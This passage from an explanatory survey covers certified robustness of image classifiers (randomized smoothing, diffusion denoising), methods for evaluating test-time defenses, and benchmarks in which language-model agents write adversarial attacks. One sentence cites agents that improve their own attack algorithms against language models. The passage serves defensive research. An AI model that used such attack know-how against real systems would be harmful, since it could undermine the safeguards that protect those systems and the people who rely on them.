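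The proof works by finding the worst possible $f$. Altering the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the move is small compared with the noise. Cohen and colleagues show that the classifier which loses most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. It still gives label A with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, and every other classifier does at least as well. In the example:

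| Length of the perturbation | Lowest possible probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.64 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 41% |

Label A keeps its majority up to a radius of 0.64. Nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because the flat-boundary classifier's prediction changes just beyond 0.64.

### From a radius to a pixel budget

The usual CIFAR-10 budget limits the change to each pixel value, while this radius limits the length of the whole perturbation. Changing all 3,072 values by the same amount produces a perturbation about 55.4 times as long as that amount, so a radius of 0.64 covers every attack that changes each value by up to about 2.9/255. Changing every value by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 1.74. To cover it with the same noise, the top class would need a probability of about 99.97%.

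The gap is wider on ImageNet, where an image has 150,528 values. Changing every value by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 6.1, while a radius of 0.5 only covers changing every value by about a third of 1/255.

The radius also covers some attacks outside the usual budget. For example, a perturbation of length 0.64 can change a single value by 163 steps out of 255.

### Counting the copies

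Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies to guess the top label, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound on that label's probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that get the correct label and a radius of at least a given size, so abstentions count as errors.

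The number of copies limits the radius even if every copy gets the same label. These limits follow from Cohen and colleagues' formula, with noise of 0.5:

| Copies | Largest possible radius | Per pixel value on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 3.5/255 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 7.4/255 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 8.8/255 |

On a 2018 graphics card, certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Labelling an image without computing its radius takes far fewer noisy copies than certifying it. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary images, compared with 4% for 1,000 copies and 1% for 10,000.

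An attacker can cause many more abstentions without leaving the certified radius. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.6 may lower the probability of A to 53%. With 100 copies, the procedure answers only if about 67 of them agree, so it would abstain more than 99% of the time. The certificate describes an ideal vote over infinitely many copies, so a system that uses 100 may give no label within the radius, though it will almost never give a wrong one. Cohen and colleagues note this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top label keeps a clear lead.

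### Denoising before an ordinary classifier

The theorem holds for any $f$, but the radius is useful only if $f$ recognizes very noisy images. Ordinary classifiers don't, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. On ImageNet, one classifier labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. Another labelled 57% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1.0.

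Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided further training by putting a public diffusion model in front of a public classifier. The two networks together count as $f$, so the theorem applies unchanged. For each of thousands of noisy copies of the input, the method matches the noise to the level the diffusion model expects, runs that model once to predict the clean image, and classifies the prediction.

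With 10,000 copies per image, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 71.1% at radius 0.5, where the previous best was 57%, and 54.3% at radius 1.0. Accuracy on unaltered images was 82.8% for the first result and 77.1% for the second, compared with 88.6% for the classifier alone. Some of the gain comes from training the classifier on more images than its rivals used.

Carlini and colleagues found that a classifier recognized images more easily after one large denoising step than after many small steps like DiffPure's. Many small steps produce sharper pictures, but under heavy noise they add false details and sometimes change the object. A denoiser that takes several steps without adding noise did better still on CIFAR-10, raising one classifier's accuracy on images with noise of 0.5 from 64.0% to 73.0%.

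### One noise level for every image

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this for Carlini and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 copies per image:

| Noise | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 28.58% | 0% |
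| 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 19.34% | 7.32% |

Smoothing with normal noise is a poor way to certify robustness to 8/255, the usual budget. A radius of 1.75 is just enough to cover that budget, and the best guaranteed accuracy in the last column is 7.32%. The small five-layer network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a guaranteed accuracy of 32.24% at the same budget, from a proof that deals with per-pixel changes directly.

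Sun and colleagues address this by choosing the noise separately for each image. An attacker might then alter an image to get a worse choice of noise. They prove that the guarantee still holds if the choice stays the same everywhere within the radius, and they ensure this by smoothing the network that makes the choice. The final radius is the smaller of the radius for the choice and the radius for the label. They checked their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 45.27%, compared with 39.15% for the best earlier method of this kind, and at radius 1.75 it was 8.83%. Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1.

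In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to a diffusion model that takes many steps and repeatedly uses the input image. They treat each step as a noisy measurement of the image and use tools from differential privacy to add up how much all the steps reveal. This partly closes the gap between certified smoothing and purifiers like GDMP, which have no proof.

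### The best certified results so far

The highest certified accuracy on ImageNet appears to come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). The denoiser estimates the noise imperfectly, so the classifier receives slightly unusual images. To address this, the method searches for the noise that makes the denoised image hardest to classify and trains the classifier on the results.

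| ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Lei and colleagues, January 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, September 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| Sun and colleagues, December 2025 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested certification on only 100 ImageNet images, so their 74% has a margin of error of about nine points. In the same test, a version of Carlini and colleagues' method with a retrained classifier scored 68%, six images fewer. Sun and colleagues use one system for every radius, while the other rows show the best noise level for each column.

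On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracies that Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 still look like the best at small radii, with 79.3% at 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5 after some retraining. Hedayatnia and colleagues have the best at larger radii, with 54.6% at 0.75 and 46.6% at 1.0.

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025), also in the table, matters more for its speed than its accuracy. It trains one network to both denoise and classify. A smaller version took 6 seconds to certify an ImageNet image using 10,000 noisy copies, and had 62.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. DensePure, an earlier method that denoises in several steps and votes over repeated runs, took 52 minutes per image and had 64.6%.

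Other work tries to reduce the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of it with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network, and reports nearly ten times faster certification. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes "proxy" certificates that take less computation and have marginal guarantees, which usually hold on average over images, not for each one.

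The main alternative to smoothing uses no random draws. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a network in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. A small change to the image can then change the scores only slightly, so the gap between the top two scores gives a certified radius in a single run, with complete certainty. The largest model has two billion parameters and reaches 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.0, far below the 64% from smoothing. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt reaches 55.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.42 and 92.7% accuracy on unaltered images.

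### Why a better attack can't lower these figures

DiffPure's score fell when people computed better gradients, but masked gradients, a badly chosen loss or too few attack steps can't inflate a certified figure. The evaluator counts labels on noisy copies of the *unaltered* image, and the theorem converts the count into a guarantee that covers every perturbation within the radius. A certificate can still be wrong because of a bug or, with a one-in-a-thousand chance for each image, an unlucky sample.

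The guarantee also applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the label of any single copy. In the example with a top-class probability of 0.9, one noisy copy in ten gets the wrong label even without an attack. A defense that classified a single copy would do badly under resubmission, as DiffPure did.

DiffPure could have a certificate too. It begins by adding normal noise, and Cohen and colleagues allow $f$ to be random, so every later step can count as part of $f$. The proof then covers a majority vote over many purifications. But DiffPure's noise on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a $\sigma$ of only about 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. Even if 100,000 purified copies all had the same label, the radius would be about 0.65, or 3/255 per pixel value. The theorem covers neither the 8/255 perturbations nor the single purification in DiffPure's original claim.

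### Do certificates cover realistic attacks?

Kassis and colleagues left certified purifiers out of their attacks on DiffPure and similar defenses. They object that the guarantees hold only for small perturbations, so they don't cover changes that exceed the certified radius but that people still can't see. They also call the thousands of samples needed per image computationally prohibitive.

Computing time is the weakest objection. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 smoothing system classifies 825 noisy copies a second on one A100 graphics card, so 100,000 copies of an image take about two minutes. That is too slow for a busy service, and the full test set would take two weeks. But a DiffPure vote over 128 copies takes 26.5 seconds. The smoothing system could classify nearly 22,000 copies in that time because it runs the diffusion model only once per copy.

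A certifier could also reply that every robustness score depends on a budget. Kassis and colleagues' own low-frequency attack goes outside the usual budget, and a certificate at least states exactly which changes it covers. Certifiers can also use noise other than Gaussian, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that different noise distributions certify different kinds of perturbation. Uniform noise, for example, gives guarantees when the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values.

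The objection about size is much harder to answer. Low-frequency changes, small rotations and shifted pixels can have a large ℓ2 norm while leaving the picture looking the same. Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which severely reduces accuracy. The largest ImageNet radius that Hedayatnia and colleagues report is 3.0, where certified accuracy is 29%. That radius covers a change of just under 2/255 to every pixel value, about half the usual budget.

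## Can the evaluation of these defenses be standardized?

Certificates cover only small perturbations, so people will go on judging most randomized, purifying and detecting defenses by attacking them. RobustBench shuts these defenses out because no automatic attack scores them reliably. A standard evaluation that let them in would need at least four things:

- Correct gradients through the whole defense. Better gradients account for most of DiffPure's fall from about 70% to about 47% on CIFAR-10.
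- A rule for scoring random behavior. Under the same attack, DiffPure's score more than doubles if ten copies vote on the label instead of one wrong copy counting as a failure.
- A fixed computing budget, because a slow defense can look strong simply because the evaluator gave up early.
- The score of the static model under an equally strong attack. The anti-adversary's score looked respectable, but the network scored the same without it.

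Designers of diffusion purifiers share an informal standard, which they copy from earlier papers. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) is typical. It tests on 512 CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images, the same number as its predecessors, because adaptive attacks take so long, and it uses AutoAttack's randomized mode and BPDA+EOT. With 512 images, a score near 50% is uncertain by about four points either way. A more serious problem is that both attacks overestimated DiffPure's robustness, so papers that copy the procedure can be compared with one another but repeat its mistakes.

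### Six steps for a test-time defense

In 2022, Croce and colleagues attacked nine test-time defenses, then wrote six recommendations for evaluating new ones. To apply them to an invented example, suppose a team puts a purifier in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The purifier adds a little random noise, then takes ten signed gradient steps to make a second network rate the image as more natural. The CIFAR-10 network alone has 55% robust accuracy, and the team claims 66% with the purifier. The figures in the table are also invented.

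| Step | What the evaluator does | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transfer | Attacks the static network and sends the results to the full defense, keeping the most harmful perturbation even where it failed | 60% |
| 2. Black-box checks | Runs Square Attack, which needs scores, and RayS, which needs only labels, with and without the purifier | 65% with, 65% without |
| 3. White-box attack | Runs APGD through the whole defense, with several losses and restarts | 63% |
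| 4. BPDA | Replaces the purifier's backward pass with the identity, then tries averaging gradients over the intermediate images | 59%, then 57% |
| 5. Randomness | Adds EOT, with 20 draws per step | 55% |
| 6. Tailored attack | Looks for perturbations that the second network will push in the wrong direction | 53% |

The black-box checks already suggest that the purifier adds nothing. The result of step 3 should worry the evaluator, because an attack that uses full knowledge of the defense did worse than one that ignored the purifier. The likely reason is the sign function in the loop, so the evaluator moves on to BPDA. He then counts an image as robust only if every attack failed on it, which might bring the score to 52%. He should score the static network the same way.

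The fifth recommendation also allows the evaluator to fix the random seed instead of averaging. When Croce and colleagues did this with the defense by Mao and colleagues, its accuracy fell from 58.4% to 56.4%, compared with 59.4% for the static model. So the random draws added about two points, and the optimization apparently added nothing.

An outsider trying to refute a claim can stop testing once an attack lowers the defense's score to the static model's. The designers claim that no attack can do this, so they have no such stopping point.

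Croce and colleagues write that each defense has peculiarities that make standardization difficult, and they don't present their list as a standard test. The most effective attack differed across their nine cases, but nearly all of those attacks reused published techniques. This suggests that a benchmark could standardize the order of work and the list of techniques, and leave the final attack to the evaluator.

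### Planting a weakness

Even a careful evaluator who finds no adversarial examples doesn't know whether the defense is strong or the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, address this by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it. For each test image, their binarization test works as follows:

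1. Make random altered copies of the image, some well inside the perturbation budget and some exactly on its edge.
2. Run all the copies through the defended network, up to but not including its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that answers "0" for the original and the inner copies, and "1" for the copies on the edge.
4. Run the attack from the original evaluation on this new two-class network, starting from the original image.

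If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every copy on the edge is an adversarial example, so a good attack must succeed. The test score is the share of images on which the tested attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones, because some attacks fail only when logits are very large or very small.

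The test must not be too easy, so they also try about as many random perturbations as the attack makes queries to the network. If random guessing does as well as the attack, a high score is not evidence that the attack is strong. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and relaxing it until the attack succeeds on nearly every image.

Detectors need two versions of the test, and an adequate attack passes both. In the regular version, the planted examples are images that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything, so the inverted version flips the detector's decisions and plants images that it would normally reject.

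Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, all of which turned out to be far weaker than their designers had reported. Eleven evaluations failed. Two of the eleven concerned defenses that nobody had yet broken, so here the test gave a real warning:

| Defense | Reported accuracy | Original attack's test score | New attack's test score | Accuracy under the new attack |
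|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues (a training method) | 60.15% | 0.04 | 1.0 | at most 1% |
| Yang and colleagues (a detector) | 99% | 0.26 regular, 0.63 inverted | 0.99 | under 12% |

Sarkar and colleagues' code let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack, so the attack targeted a slightly different network each time. Freezing the statistics and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 was enough to fix the attack. Yang and colleagues' attack did not take their detector into account.

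Two faulty evaluations passed the test. The attack by Sen and colleagues pushed each image away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't detect this flaw because its two-class network always labels the original image correctly. In the other evaluation, by Zhang and Wang, random perturbations succeeded on the test more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test any harder.

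A pass is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the planted example may be easier to reach than the real ones, and the test doesn't catch mistakes in how the evaluator calls the attack. A fail doesn't show that the defense is weak either. Four of the improved attacks in the study also scored below 0.95, although they had broken their targets. An attack that produces adversarial examples needs no further support, so the test matters when an attack finds none.

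The test also fits some defenses better than others. It assumes that a network ends in a linear layer, and it had to be adapted for those that don't. The evaluation of Mixup Inference, a randomized defense, skipped a few images because the new layer could not separate the copies. Diffusion purifiers would probably make this problem worse. DiffPure's noise is about five times the usual budget, so after purification the last layer may be unable to tell the inner copies from the edge copies.

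### Searching for an attack automatically

Tramèr and colleagues stated in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of the process in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They noticed that human attackers mostly recombine the same components, and built a tool, A³, that searches through the combinations.

The tool first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack. It tries removing each layer whose input and output have the same size, and tries the identity and two small trained networks as stand-ins for BPDA. Then it chooses among eight attack algorithms, several loss functions, and settings such as the number of steps and EOT draws. It tries 64 candidates on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, tests those on more images, and repeats until one remains. It then looks for another attack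 to use on the images where the first one failed, and usually stops after three attacks.

Yao and colleagues ran A³ on 24 defenses and compared it with AutoAttack, to which they had added BPDA so that it could run on all of them. A³ lowered robust accuracy by at least three points on ten defenses. On the others the two were about equal, and A³'s attacks typically ran twice as fast. Here are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

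| Defense | Budget | AutoAttack | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading adversarially trained models | 8/255 | 57.1% to 62.8% | within 0.1 points |
| One of those models with random rotation added | 8/255 | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues, three attacks | 0.03 | 77.64% | 39.54% |
| Same detector, eight attacks | 0.03 | 77.64% | 26.87% |
| Adversarially trained k-winners-take-all, usual time limit | 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% |
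| Same network, 30 seconds per image for each attack | 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% |

The search gained nothing on ordinary adversarial training but a lot on the kinds of defense that RobustBench excludes or flags. On the detector, it eventually beat the designers' adaptive attack, which had left 31.6% even with black-box attacks added. The network with random rotation did worse than the same network without it, which keeps 60.01%. Some of the gain on randomized defenses may come from Yao and colleagues' choice to compare against AutoAttack's randomized mode, which stops early.

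The last two rows make it hard to rely on a single number. The tool and the defense are the same in both, but the measured accuracy differs by 46 points because Yao and colleagues raised the time limit from at most three seconds to 30. The longer search took nearly 26 hours on one graphics card, and the resulting attack took another 38.

A³ is also limited to combining attack techniques that people have put into it. Against a detector by Hu and colleagues, it found a fairly weak attack that evaded detection because it didn't make the classifier overconfident, leaving 3.07% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues had reached 0% with an attack designed by hand. That gap is small, but A³'s toolbox has nothing like the surrogate process for diffusion models or the averaging over intermediate images that defeated SOAP. Yao and colleagues expected people to keep inventing new kinds of attack and adding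 them to the tool.

### Language-model agents as attackers

An agent that writes its own code can go beyond a list of attack components. In AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, such an agent must alter 1,000 images, and a defense counts as broken if its accuracy on them falls below half of its accuracy on unaltered images.

Much of the published code for defenses is hard to run, which is a problem for any evaluation standard. While building the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues picked 211 varied papers that proposed a defense and linked to code. After a few hours' work on each, they could run the code for only 46, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. Even if a leaderboard required an adaptive evaluation of every defense, outsiders couldn't check the evaluations of defenses whose code doesn't run.

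Their agent works in four stages. It has to get the defense running as a function from image to scores, make that function differentiable, run a one-step attack to see if the gradient helps, and extend the attack to many steps. Of the 51 real implementations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 through the first stage, 22 through the second, 13 through the third and 11 through the last. Some randomized defenses failed at the first stage because the model didn't recognize that its copy was correct when the outputs didn't match exactly. When masked gradients made the multi-step attack fail, the model never found the right fix. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, and the models spent most of their time on these calling functions that don't exist in that version.

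The scores rose within a few months. The version that Carlini and colleagues published at ICML in July 2025 adds a newer model and a combination of several agents:

| Agent | 24 clean exercises | 51 real implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models. The newest model listed in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the web page with the agents' logs, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many of the failures were ordinary software problems, so scores may well have risen since. More recent evidence comes from attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents that repeatedly improved their own attack algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods, though they did much worse without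 a library of earlier attacks to start from.

A score of 100% may be impossible, because the benchmark includes some adversarial training, which does work. The success criterion is also wrong for most test-time defenses. A purifier that adds nothing to a network with 88% clean accuracy and 55% robust accuracy would never count as broken, because 55% is more than half of 88%. The average accuracy remaining after an agent's attacks, which Carlini and colleagues also report, is a better measure for these defenses. It is 85.8% without any attack, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced it to 63.5%.

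### Attacks at equal budgets

A standard evaluation needs some agreement on how much computation an attack may use. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine networks, and allowed each implementation 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward and backward passes. Its software wraps the network, counts the passes, and saves the best adversarial image found, whereas many attack programs return only the last one.

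They score an attack by how close it comes to the best result that any of the attacks achieved. Plot the network's accuracy against the perturbation budget, up to the budget $\epsilon_0$ at which the best combined result reaches zero. A stronger attack leaves a smaller area $A$ under the curve. The optimality score is

$$\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A_{\text{best}}},$$

where $\rho$ is the accuracy on unaltered images. If $\rho$ is 0.9 and $\epsilon_0$ is 10 steps out of 255, the whole box has area 9. If the best result leaves an area of 3 and the attack in question leaves 4.5, its score is 4.5/6, or 75%.

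With the usual limit on the change to each pixel, the two forms of APGD scored highest on CIFAR-10, at 97.6% and 97.5%, which is reassuring for users of AutoAttack because it relies on them. But an attack's score can depend heavily on whose code is used. When the limit was on the sum of the pixel changes, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in the ART library. ART restarts the attack five times by default instead of once, and the restarts used up the allowed computation. On ImageNet, with the usual per-pixel limit, the AdvLib version scored 97%, while the original, which had a different default loss, scored 39.1%. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that people should audit an attack's code before they trust it.

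Counting passes is a good way to limit an attack, and better than fixing its computing time. A time limit that allows 1,000 gradients on a plain network would allow about two on the same network protected by SOAP, so a designer could raise a defense's score just by making it slower. If the standard counts runs of the whole defense, the attacker gets the same number of tries against every defense.

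But 2,000 passes is too few for a very random defense. They allow 1,000 gradients, or 100 steps with ten draws each, and Liu and colleagues' PGD attack on DiffPure used four times as many gradients. The optimality score is also weak because it compares attacks only with one another. If a defense masked its gradients so well that all 102 attacks did badly, the least bad of them would still score close to 100%. Cinà and colleagues included a k-winners-take-all network among their nine, but no purifier or detector, and they say the benchmark is currently limited to gradient attacks on image models. A planted weakness would give AttackBench the fixed point of comparison it lacks.

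### Exclusion, separate tracks or mandatory attacks

The argument for keeping RobustBench's rules is that they make its scores roughly comparable across entries. If Tramèr and colleagues are right that a good attack always needs tuning to the defense, a leaderboard for the excluded kinds of defense would partly measure how much effort went into each attack, and the top entry might be one that nobody had tried hard to break. Lucas and colleagues found that randomness mostly hinders the evaluator, which also gives the rules some support.

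Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein helped write both the 2020 paper that called the rules unavoidable and the 2022 paper by Croce and colleagues that said the rules "may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models". The team has responded by inviting adaptive attacks from outsiders, as in the RobustBench README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, but the invitation covers only models already on the leaderboard, not the excluded ones.

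Other researchers would put the burden of proof on the designers. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A reader who finds a hole in a proof doesn't also have to disprove the theorem, and likewise a defense should count as not robust until its evaluation holds up. Räber and colleagues say that reported robustness has often been too high for defenses that lacked strong, tailored tests. But making adaptive attacks compulsory would not be enough alone. Most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented had already been tested with one, and the designers had done it badly. A compulsory planted-weakness test would at least give reviewers a number to check.

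Nobody seems to have proposed a separate track in detail, though the RobustBench team hoped early on to extend the benchmark to test-time defenses. Such a track looks feasible if it isn't presented as a ranking. For each defense, it could list the lowest accuracy anyone has measured, the static model's accuracy under the same attack effort, the attack's score on the planted-weakness test, and the number of gradients used. Most of the nine defenses from 2022 would have shown no gain over their static models in this table. Readers now have to know which paper to look up to find that out.

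The attacks would cost less to write than they used to. In early 2025, an agent's attempt on one defense in AutoAdvExBench cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees. Running them is harder. At the speeds Kassis and colleagues measured, running one attack on one purifier over 1,000 images would occupy a graphics card for about 20 days.
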